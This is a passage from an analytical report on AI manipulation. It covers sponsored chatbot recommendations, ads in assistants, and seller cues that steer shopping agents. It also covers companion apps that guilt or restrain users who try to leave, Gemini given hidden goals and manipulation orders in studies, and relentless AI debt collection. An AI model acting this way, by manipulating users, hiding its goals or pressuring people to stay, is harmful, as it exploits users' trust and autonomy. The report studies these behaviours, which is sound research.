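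The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship and let them decide again. In the persuasion condition, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points to 32.4 per cent, almost the same as the 31.8 per cent in the search condition. If the assistant had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money.

The case for harm starts with that 5-point fall, which looks small because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 404 people in the persuasion condition, about 152 had kept their book, and 26 of those switched to the money once they knew the truth. That is about one in six, compared with about one in thirteen in the search condition. Some may have switched out of annoyance at learning that the experiment was about manipulation, rather than disappointment with the book. But even annoyance suggests that they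 would not have accepted the chatbot's methods if they had known about them.

The choice between the book and $1 is also a crude measure of harm. Most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that usually costs several times as much, so few of them can have wanted their book badly. The experiment didn't include an assistant that tries to find the best book for the shopper, which is the comparison that matters most to her. Most people in the persuasion condition presumably thought they were using one, and nobody knows how much better they would have done with it.

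The method was manipulative on most accounts, whatever the shoppers lost. Because sponsorship was random, the chatbot's enthusiasm was no evidence that a book suited the reader, and it would have promoted any of the other four just as hard. This clearly fits Klenk's definition of manipulation, which requires indifference to whether a method reveals reasons. In the two conditions without labels, the influence was also hidden, which Susser and his co-authors require for manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this a process harm even if every reader loved her book.

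In a real shop, a chatbot that persuaded shoppers to buy sponsored books would also hurt sellers who hadn't paid for promotion. Out of 1,000 shoppers, the number choosing an unsponsored book would fall from 732 to 388. These sellers would lose nearly half their sales, even if their books were good.

The experiment covered one cheap type of product in one short session. A disappointing novel wastes a few dollars and an evening, while a poor choice of laptop or insurance policy can cost hundreds of dollars. Shoppers may look harder at expensive purchases, and in real life they can read independent reviews, which the researchers asked participants not to do. Someone who uses the same assistant every week might grow to distrust it or rely on it more. The sponsored products were chosen at random, which probably made the chatbots less persuasive than they would be with real advertisers, who pay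 to reach people likely to want their product. That targeting would also reduce the harm, because more of those people would get something they like.

Other research suggests that the cost to shoppers can be much higher when prices differ. *Just Ask for a Table* describes work by Wu and colleagues on 23 language models. When an operator's instructions gently nudged them, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The study measured only what the models recommended, and travellers might have rejected the flight because of its price. But a traveller who followed the advice would lose money, a harm the book experiment could not show.

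### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

The companies behind the major assistants do not openly sell the kind of promotion tested in the persuasion condition. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the companies' official policies as of May 2026 and found no publicly documented auction for space inside a generated answer. Ads are usually labelled and placed next to the answer.

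OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), each ad is labeled and visually separate from the answer, and advertisers never see the conversation. The company chooses ads based on the topic of the chat and the user's past chats and responses to earlier ads. During the test, it kept ads away from health and politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports.

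Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI announced in August that its ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026), and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. When the search consultancy SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts, ads appeared on 25 to 30 per cent of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

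Qiu and Mei found that other companies set different limits on advertising in their AI products. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer, with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Google may place ads above or below AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, and in some countries inside them. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its platforms. Perplexity says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

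Outsiders find it hard to check whether ads affect the answers. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a system recommends a product with a commercial intervention, minus the probability without it. Salvi and colleagues could measure a difference of this kind because they controlled the instructions. Adding persuasion to placement raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 points, from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a good mattress sees only one answer and can't tell what it would have been without the advertisers.

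The independent evidence so far mostly concerns the ads themselves. Emma Lurie and three colleagues published an audit in August that used 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts. Lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That raises a question of fairness but doesn't show whether the ads changed any answers. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), an analysis by the marketing company KampaignLab, found that answers did not cite 88 per cent of the advertisers whose ads appeared beside them. This is weak evidence for the companies' promise, because we would expect it if advertisers can't pay for mentions, but also if paying helped only some of them.

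Researchers could run a better test because OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. They could put the same thousands of questions to accounts with and without ads, then count how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. This would detect an ad system that influences the answers, but not favouritism built into every account.

Such leaks are a real possibility if a model can read the ads. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) tested 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent. Separating the ad from the answer on the screen therefore protects the user only if the company also keeps the ad out of the text the model reads.

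Companies may come under pressure to make their ads more persuasive. A visit from a ChatGPT ad earns shops $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing "Sponsored Agents", which chat with users after they click on an ad.

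Persuasion with labels is the condition in the book experiment that comes closest to this. A sponsored agent is more honest than a secretly biased assistant, since the user chose to talk to a business and has little reason to expect neutral advice. But she may extend some of her trust in ChatGPT to the agent, especially if it looks and sounds the same. OpenAI could reduce that risk by limiting what such agents may say about competitors.

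### Selling to the software

Some people now let an AI agent compare products or even buy one for them, which gives sellers a reason to influence the agent instead of the person. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed language models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one description, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of these sentences looked about equally effective, each winning at least 95 per cent of choices, but the price rises they offset ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. With the strongest, a seller could charge about $121 for $100 headphones and still win half the time. One of the strongest was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", tested against "1 out of 10 buyers returns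 it", which states the same fact. A seller may not even need real customers. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* describes an invented deodorant brand that ChatGPT, using web search, listed first in answers to four narrow questions three weeks after the brand's website went up. The brand never appeared in answers to general questions or in answers from Claude or Gemini. Labels seem to work better on agents than on people, as *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that a "Sponsored" label makes an agent less likely to choose a product. That protects the buyer from open advertising, but it gives sellers a reason to put their persuasion in the product description, where no label is required and the buyer may never look.

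## Companion apps that pressure users not to leave

The chatbots in the book experiment had one short session to make one sale. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, depend on a longer relationship. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, and tend to earn more when people stay longer and come back. Their users are also more emotionally involved in the conversation than someone looking for a novel. About half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to earlier research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

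### Why a goodbye matters

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. Some users say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend. The researchers searched conversations with three chatbots for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained one, rising to more than half among some of the longest.

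When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that they are about to leave and still has time to try to keep them. Goodbyes come most often from people in the middle of a long conversation, who are the app's keenest users. The paper calls an emotional appeal at this moment a conversational dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make.

### Six ways to keep someone talking

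The researchers audited six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companions' replies to these farewells and sorted them by hand. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but GPT-4o sent the farewells and only the replies were real.

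Suppose Tom has an exam in the morning and tells his companion app at 11 p.m. that he is going to bed. The replies in this table are invented, but the percentages come from the audit.

| Tactic | Reply to Tom | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "Bed already? It's only eleven." | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "The nights are so long when you leave me alone." | 21.1% |
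| Pressure to respond | "Why now? Did I say something wrong?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Okay, but I wrote you a poem today. Want to see it?" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "I lock the door and pocket the key." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | "So what did your sister say about the flat?" | 3.2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100, presumably because some replies used two tactics at once.

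PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 per cent of farewells, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.AI to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; with it included, the rate is 31 per cent. These figures come from the latest version of the paper; an earlier version gave 43 per cent and had a different list of tactics.

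The most common tactic in the audit, premature exit, can be mild. A friend who says "You're leaving already?" is usually being polite. Even if we excuse every such reply, about a quarter of the five apps' replies used another tactic.

### What people did after saying goodbye

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments with 3,300 people, but the paper reports three, whose analyses included 3,458 American adults in total.

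In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The website then told them their time was up and asked them to choose a farewell. Jessie replied to a control group with a plain goodbye. Five other groups each got a reply that used a different tactic; the researchers didn't test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye. Everyone then saw a button to end the conversation but could keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers later paid a bonus for the extra time, but participants didn't know they would get it, so they had no financial reason to stay.

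All five tactics kept people talking. People in the control group, who got a plain goodbye, stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages, or about one for every four people. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which appeals to the fear of missing out, stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper describes this as a rise of up to 14 times, which counts only the increase, so they sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the control group. The multiple is this large partly because the control group sent so few messages.

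An extra 82 seconds matters little to one person, but if an app's users said goodbye a million times a day and behaved like the people in this experiment, the app would gain nearly 23,000 hours of use a day.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect because the control group received a plain goodbye, which leaves nothing to answer. A friendly message asking whether the person had enjoyed the chat would also have drawn some replies, but no group received one.

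To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of "one more thing". After every tactic, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits short, irritated answers. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. The evidence on anger is limited because people rated their feelings after the conversation ended, and a longer argument with the chatbot may have made them angry.

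The evidence on curiosity is better. In the second experiment, 1,160 people chatted with Jessie for 5 or 15 minutes, then got either a plain goodbye or the promise of "one more thing". The promise raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked equally well after the shorter chat, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship. Jessie made the same promise to everyone in the group, whatever they had talked about, so unlike a novelist's cliffhanger, it gave nobody a particular reason to stay.

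Politeness may matter as much as curiosity or anger, though the questionnaires did not measure it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued in the first experiment. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent of people replied politely, 31 per cent were curious and 15 per cent objected. The polite ones knew they were talking to software but still used the manners they would use with a person. When the chatbot asked "Don't I matter to you at all?", one of them answered "You have been more than enough".

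The absence of guilt is weak evidence about long relationships, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he responded by asking what was worrying it. In the most serious case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship, which frightened her although she knew it wasn't a person. Sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that appeals to guilt affect people more after weeks or months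 than they did in the laboratory.

### What the tactics cost a company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange between a user and an app from an invented company, then gave ratings from 0 to 100. The table compares three of those ratings with the number of messages each tactic gained in the first experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Would quit the app | Would warn others | Company deserves to be sued |
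|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 37 |

Messages that begged users to stay or tried to restrain them did the most damage to the company's reputation. Appeals to the fear of missing out drew the most additional messages from users and caused the company no measurable harm. However, participants were reacting to a few lines from an app they didn't know, and people attached to a companion might be more forgiving or more resentful.

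De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation that relies on fear of missing out. His data are less clear. Readers in the third experiment rated that kind of reply as more manipulative than the plain one, but they didn't hold it against the company. People may also notice manipulation more easily when a survey asks about it than in the middle of a chat. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

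Companies could use the table to choose the tactic that delays users longest and that they resent least. *Manipulative tactics of AI chatbots*, published by msg global, the employer of one of the paper's authors, advises businesses to prefer "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" to guilt and coercion. That advice would protect a company's reputation, but it would also lead the company towards that same tactic. Writing with Karpas, De Freitas takes a harder line. He calls tactics that people don't notice "particularly pernicious" and suggests that regulators define which ones are acceptable.

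### Relief from loneliness, and dependence

Companions also help people, and some of the best evidence comes from the same researchers. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by De Freitas, his two co-authors and Stefano Puntoni, found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit came largely from feeling heard, and it recurred over a week of daily conversations. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in 2024 that 3 per cent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but even a few such cases would be a serious benefit.

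In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

Why people use a chatbot also seems to matter for their well-being. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and found that heavier use overall went with higher well-being. But people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they disclosed a lot about themselves.

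*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Time spent with other people largely accounted for the link. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, which in turn was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a very small difference. The study measured time with people only in the second survey, so it can't show whether chatbots replaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots.

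A companion app could ease loneliness on the evening someone uses it and still take time away from friendships over a year. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an app or not, and follow them for many months. They would also need to test the apps' replies to goodbyes separately, because these studies didn't measure whether the extra minutes users stay comfort them or deepen their dependence.

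There is some reason to expect harm, since people often say goodbye because they have something else to do, as Tom does when he needs to sleep before his exam. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent a notification that read "why are you with a person and not me right now?" If companions do harm mainly by reducing users' time with other people, messages like that are the most worrying.

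### What the makers said and changed

When *Wired* asked about the farewell study in 2025, Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. The audit's figure of 31 per cent is hard to reconcile with the claim that users can log off easily. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study and could not comment.

After a wrongful-death lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day and moved to ban them from open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Young users wrote on forums about their grief at "losing the only 'person' who listens". Their distress is evidence of dependence, but also of how much some of them valued the app. A company that suddenly withdraws a companion can hurt the people it means to protect.

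Character.ai still faces lawsuits and official investigations over harm to children, according to The News International (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and chose a buyer for the platform in December. If the court approves the sale, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). These announcements don't link the bankruptcy to farewell replies or describe how the app's characters now respond to a goodbye, and the audit's figures are at least 18 months old.

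### Design, training or imitation

The audit doesn't show why the apps reply as they do. A company may have instructed its chatbot to delay people. It may have trained the model on data about which replies keep users talking, without anyone asking it to use guilt or restraint. Or the model may have learned from novels and chat logs, in which people who are fond of each other often protest at a goodbye. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, attributes the risks of chatbots to the models and to companies' design choices. According to msg global, De Freitas has said companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing.

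The companion app Flourish lets users leave without pressuring them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour. But Flourish also differs in offering a single wellness companion, whereas on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers chose from popular characters, many of them written by users. A character written to be jealous will object to goodbyes without any instruction from the company. The companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill character from a book. The company still decides which characters to promote and what they may say.

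Chai's results are hard to explain if training on engagement causes manipulative farewells. In 2023 its researchers described training chatbots to favour replies that kept users talking, and reported conversations up to 70 per cent longer. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. It may have changed its methods by the time of the audit, or the training may have rewarded interesting conversation more than attempts to stop users leaving. The ChatGPT companion that worried about losing its user suggests imitation as a cause, since OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion. However, months of romantic conversation may have prompted the remark.

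Researchers could separate these explanations if the companies cooperated. They could read an app's hidden instructions for mentions of goodbyes, then send the same farewells to the underlying model with and without those instructions and the character's description. If the pressure disappeared when this text was removed, the instructions or the character would be responsible. If it remained, the researchers could compare versions of the model from before and after its training on user data. A sharp rise in pressure after that training would point to it as the cause. Similar rates would suggest that the model had learned the behavior earlier, probably from human writing.

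Researchers could also apply the same six categories to goodbyes between friends and in romantic fiction, as a human baseline for how much pressure is ordinary. They could compare each companion's farewell reply with its earlier messages, too. The audit analysed only the farewell reply, so it doesn't show whether a companion becomes clingier when someone tries to leave or talks that way all the time.

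The origin of the replies matters more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding whether they are manipulative. On Klenk's account, if a plea stays in an app because it keeps users there, keeping them there is its function, even if the model first copied the plea from a novel. Blame depends more on what the company knew. Any experiments the company ran on farewell replies would show whether employees saw how the replies affected time spent in the app and kept them for that reason.

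## Chatbots with a hidden goal in finance, health and debt collection

A chatbot that steers people's savings or medicines could do more damage than one that keeps them up late or sells them the wrong novel. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how far Google's Gemini 3 Pro could shift such decisions when it had a goal that users didn't know about. Most of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes the model. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, investment and health in each of the United States, Britain and India. They tried to measure process harm by counting manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by recording what people believed and did afterwards.

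### Cards, a hidden goal and orders to manipulate

In the investment studies, participants believed they were testing a new investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two invented funds. The steady fund might gain about 8 per cent in a good year and lose about 2 per cent in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25 per cent or more. Participants then learned more about the funds and divided the money again.

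Software randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of learning about the funds. The first group turned over cards with analysts' opinions that favoured one fund. The second talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one fund without inventing facts or deceiving anyone. The third also talked to Gemini, which had the same kind of secret goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

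No group talked to a helpful chatbot without a hidden goal. If the chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, the reason may be the hidden goal, or it may be that people take in more from a conversation than from a card.

The health studies worked the same way. Participants chose a concern, such as poor sleep, and compared two invented supplements. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90 per cent of users but left 30 per cent groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. The cards in these studies showed reviews from invented focus groups.

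Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after. If someone already leaned towards the promoted option, or had no preference, the researchers counted the belief as strengthened when the rating moved at least half the remaining distance to 100, for example from 60 to 80. If someone leaned the other way, the researchers counted a switch when the rating crossed the midpoint.

The studies also tested whether people would act on their new beliefs. Investors received an extra $1, which they could keep or stake on their chosen split. People in the health studies could give up part of their payment for a few days' supply of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the funds and supplements did not exist.

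### What the chatbots changed

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In the investment studies, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and 328 did not, which gives odds of 316 divided by 328, or 0.96. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 4.76, where 1 would mean no difference. The shares who strengthened their belief were 49 and 17 per cent, so people who talked to the chatbot were just under three times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times.

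The table turns the paper's counts into percentages.

| Result | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: switched to promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched to promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
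| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the investment studies, both chatbots clearly outperformed the cards on all three measures, and the hidden goal alone produced most of the effect. Users didn't seem to suspect the goal. When asked whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, they gave an average rating of 3.8 on a five-point scale.

The chatbots got more people to stake their dollar, but the experiment doesn't show that those people acted against their interests. A stake doubled if the chosen split gained more than 5 per cent, halved if it lost more than that, and otherwise stayed the same. Going by the description of the steady fund, someone who put everything into it would double their dollar in a good year and keep it in a bad one, so staking the dollar was a sensible choice.

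In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened the beliefs of fewer people than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73). A smaller share of people also switched, but that difference could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also told to manipulate, a larger share switched than with the cards, but neither chatbot clearly changed how many people paid.

These results don't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The health cards were much more persuasive than the investment cards, perhaps because reviews by ordinary users appeal to people more than analysts' opinions do. The chatbot was also worse in the health study. Participants found it repetitive and rated the version with only a hidden goal 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.1 in the investment studies. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to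 its instructions. A less repetitive model might have been more persuasive than the cards.

The policy results fell between the two. Both chatbots changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but the rise in donations could be due to chance.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and policy, Indians were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more willing to sign, seek advice or pay. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies should test for manipulation wherever they release a model. But these comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so they show that Indians responded differently to the tasks as a whole. They don't show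 whether Gemini manipulates people more easily in one country than in another.

### What reading the replies can miss

A company could test a chatbot for manipulation more cheaply by checking its replies. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight tactics, including guilt, fear, false promises, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The model found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only a hidden goal.

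The chatbot that used these tactics more than three times as often was hardly more successful. About 40 per cent of the people who talked to it signed a petition, compared with 39 per cent of those who talked to the other chatbot, and the two changed beliefs about equally often. Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the chatbot blamed outsiders or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

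An insurance assistant can push one policy by choosing which true facts to mention, much as the book-selling chatbots did with their caveats, and no single reply would look wrong. If a bank's staff read a thousand of its assistant's transcripts and found almost no threats, guilt trips or invented deadlines, that would suggest little process harm, but it wouldn't show that the assistant has little influence. To detect this kind of steering, the bank would need to read the assistant's instructions and compare its sales with those of an assistant that had no sales goal.

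The counts of manipulative tactics are also less exact than they look. The language model that counted them was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples. On difficult ones, it matched the judgement of ordinary people only 57 per cent of the time and agreed with experts only slightly more than chance would predict. Using simulated users instead of real ones saves money but also changes the count. When Gemini had only a hidden goal, 22.3 per cent of its replies to simulated users contained a tactic, over twice the rate with real people.

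### Calls to people who owe money

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied borrowers who had fallen behind on payments to a large online lender in China. These borrowers were under much more pressure than DeepMind's participants, who risked a dollar or two. The lender used both human callers and an AI caller, which it had introduced in 2018. The AI recognised speech but chose its replies from a script and had an obviously synthetic voice, so it was far less capable than a current language model.

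Its script put pressure on borrowers. The AI usually asked for repayment within two hours, but would accept payment by the end of the day if the borrower asked for more time. It might suggest borrowing from family or friends. It warned of damaged credit records and further calls, and might mention telling the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. A borrower who feared embarrassment at work therefore had a reason to pay whether or not he could afford to.

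The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. Borrowers just above and just below that limit were otherwise very similar, so their repayments could be used to compare the AI with human callers. After a month, the AI had collected less than the human callers by 9 per cent of the overdue payment. After a year, the gap was still 5 per cent.

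The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Human callers handled half throughout, while the AI handled the other half for the first few days before people took over. By the fifth day, the AI had collected less than the human callers, by 12 per cent of the overdue payment. The gap shrank to 0.8 per cent by day 30 but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the AI were one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

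Promises may explain part of the difference. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to repay if the caller was an AI rather than a person. Those who did promise the AI were also less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed to break one.

If so, the human callers did better at collecting partly because they could make borrowers feel obliged or ashamed, which is no reason to think they treated borrowers better. Repaying early spares a borrower late fees and a worse credit record, but the study measured what the lender collected. It doesn't show whether borrowers skipped meals or took out another loan to pay.

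The AI's one advantage was persistence, which is useful in a program that comforts people but makes a debt collector much harder to bear. Human callers greatly reduced their efforts after the first few weeks, while the AI kept calling people with unpaid debts almost twice a day for a year. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) notes that American rules presume a collector is harassing a debtor if it calls more than seven times in seven days. The Chinese lender's AI made nearly twice that many calls.

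*Following the Flow the Law Requires* describes a newer voice agent for debt collection that selects every sentence from a catalogue the client has approved, so lawyers can check everything it might say. This should prevent invented threats. But lawyers who approve each sentence have not approved which borrowers will hear it, and a system could still learn to reserve a sentence about family for the borrowers most upset by it.

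### Sales agents that admit to being machines

The Chinese debt collector's synthetic voice revealed that it was a machine, but other bots can pass for human. *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 paper by Xueming Luo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls offering to renew a loan. Bots that did not say they were machines sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

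That result gave companies a strong reason not to tell customers that the caller is a bot. Customers may have been wrong to reject the bot, since it made the same offer either way, but they evidently cared whether the caller was human. A company that conceals this is relying on a false belief to make the sale.

Newer trials suggest that disclosure need not reduce sales so much, although they tested text chat on shopping sites instead of phone calls. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised trials of seven uses of AI on a large retail platform. According to the summary in Tannenbaum (2026), *Selling in the Wild*, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent compared with offering no such service, and return rates did not rise.

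Tannenbaum's own trial covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Its sales agent, Javo, opened by saying it was an AI. Sites earned 10 per cent more per visitor with Javo than without an agent. On 20 sites that also had human sales staff, 11.26 per cent of visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

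These figures need outside confirmation, because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval. If they are confirmed, they may differ from Luo's results partly because shoppers opened the chat themselves, whereas Luo's customers got a call they had not asked for. People have also had seven more years to get used to talking to machines.

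Tannenbaum reports that auditors found prohibited pressure tactics, such as false scarcity, in only 0.01 per cent of Javo's replies, and that customers returned no more goods than usual. The return rate is more reassuring, because DeepMind's experiment showed that a count of tactics is a poor measure of influence. But people keep many things they did not need, so returns are an imperfect test of whether the advice was good.

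### Whether it helps to know the person

Javo's main tools were questions and product facts. Emotion AI could also let sellers tailor the message to each person, though researchers disagree about how much that adds to persuasion.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) argue in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages tailored by AI are more persuasive. In several studies with a total of 1,788 participants, they had early versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals for people with particular personalities, values or political views. Messages that matched the reader had a significant advantage in 20 of 33 tests. In most of these, though, the alternative was a message written for a different kind of person, so part of the advantage may have come from the mismatched message putting people off.

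Their last study used a better comparison. The researchers already knew the personalities of 297 people, and ChatGPT tailored an advertisement for a weekend in Rome to each person's most pronounced trait. Disorganised people, for instance, read about a trip without schedules. Participants rated the tailored advertisement 0.24 points higher than a generic one on a seven-point scale (0.16 standard deviations). They also said they would pay $58 more for the trip (0.19 standard deviations). Tailored advertisements for trainers had no clear effect. In a separate preregistered study, people liked tailored messages better but were not willing to pay significantly more. None of the studies involved actual purchases.

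The main evidence on the other side comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Giving a model information about the person, such as their initial opinion, age or party, added only 0.43 points to its effect, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A basic instruction to be persuasive had an effect of 8.34 points, and telling the model to use facts and evidence added another 2.29.

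On these figures, a bank's assistant would sell more if the bank had it offer plenty of information than if the bank gave it details about the customer. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A customer who hears 20 claims in a few minutes can't check them all, and some may be false.

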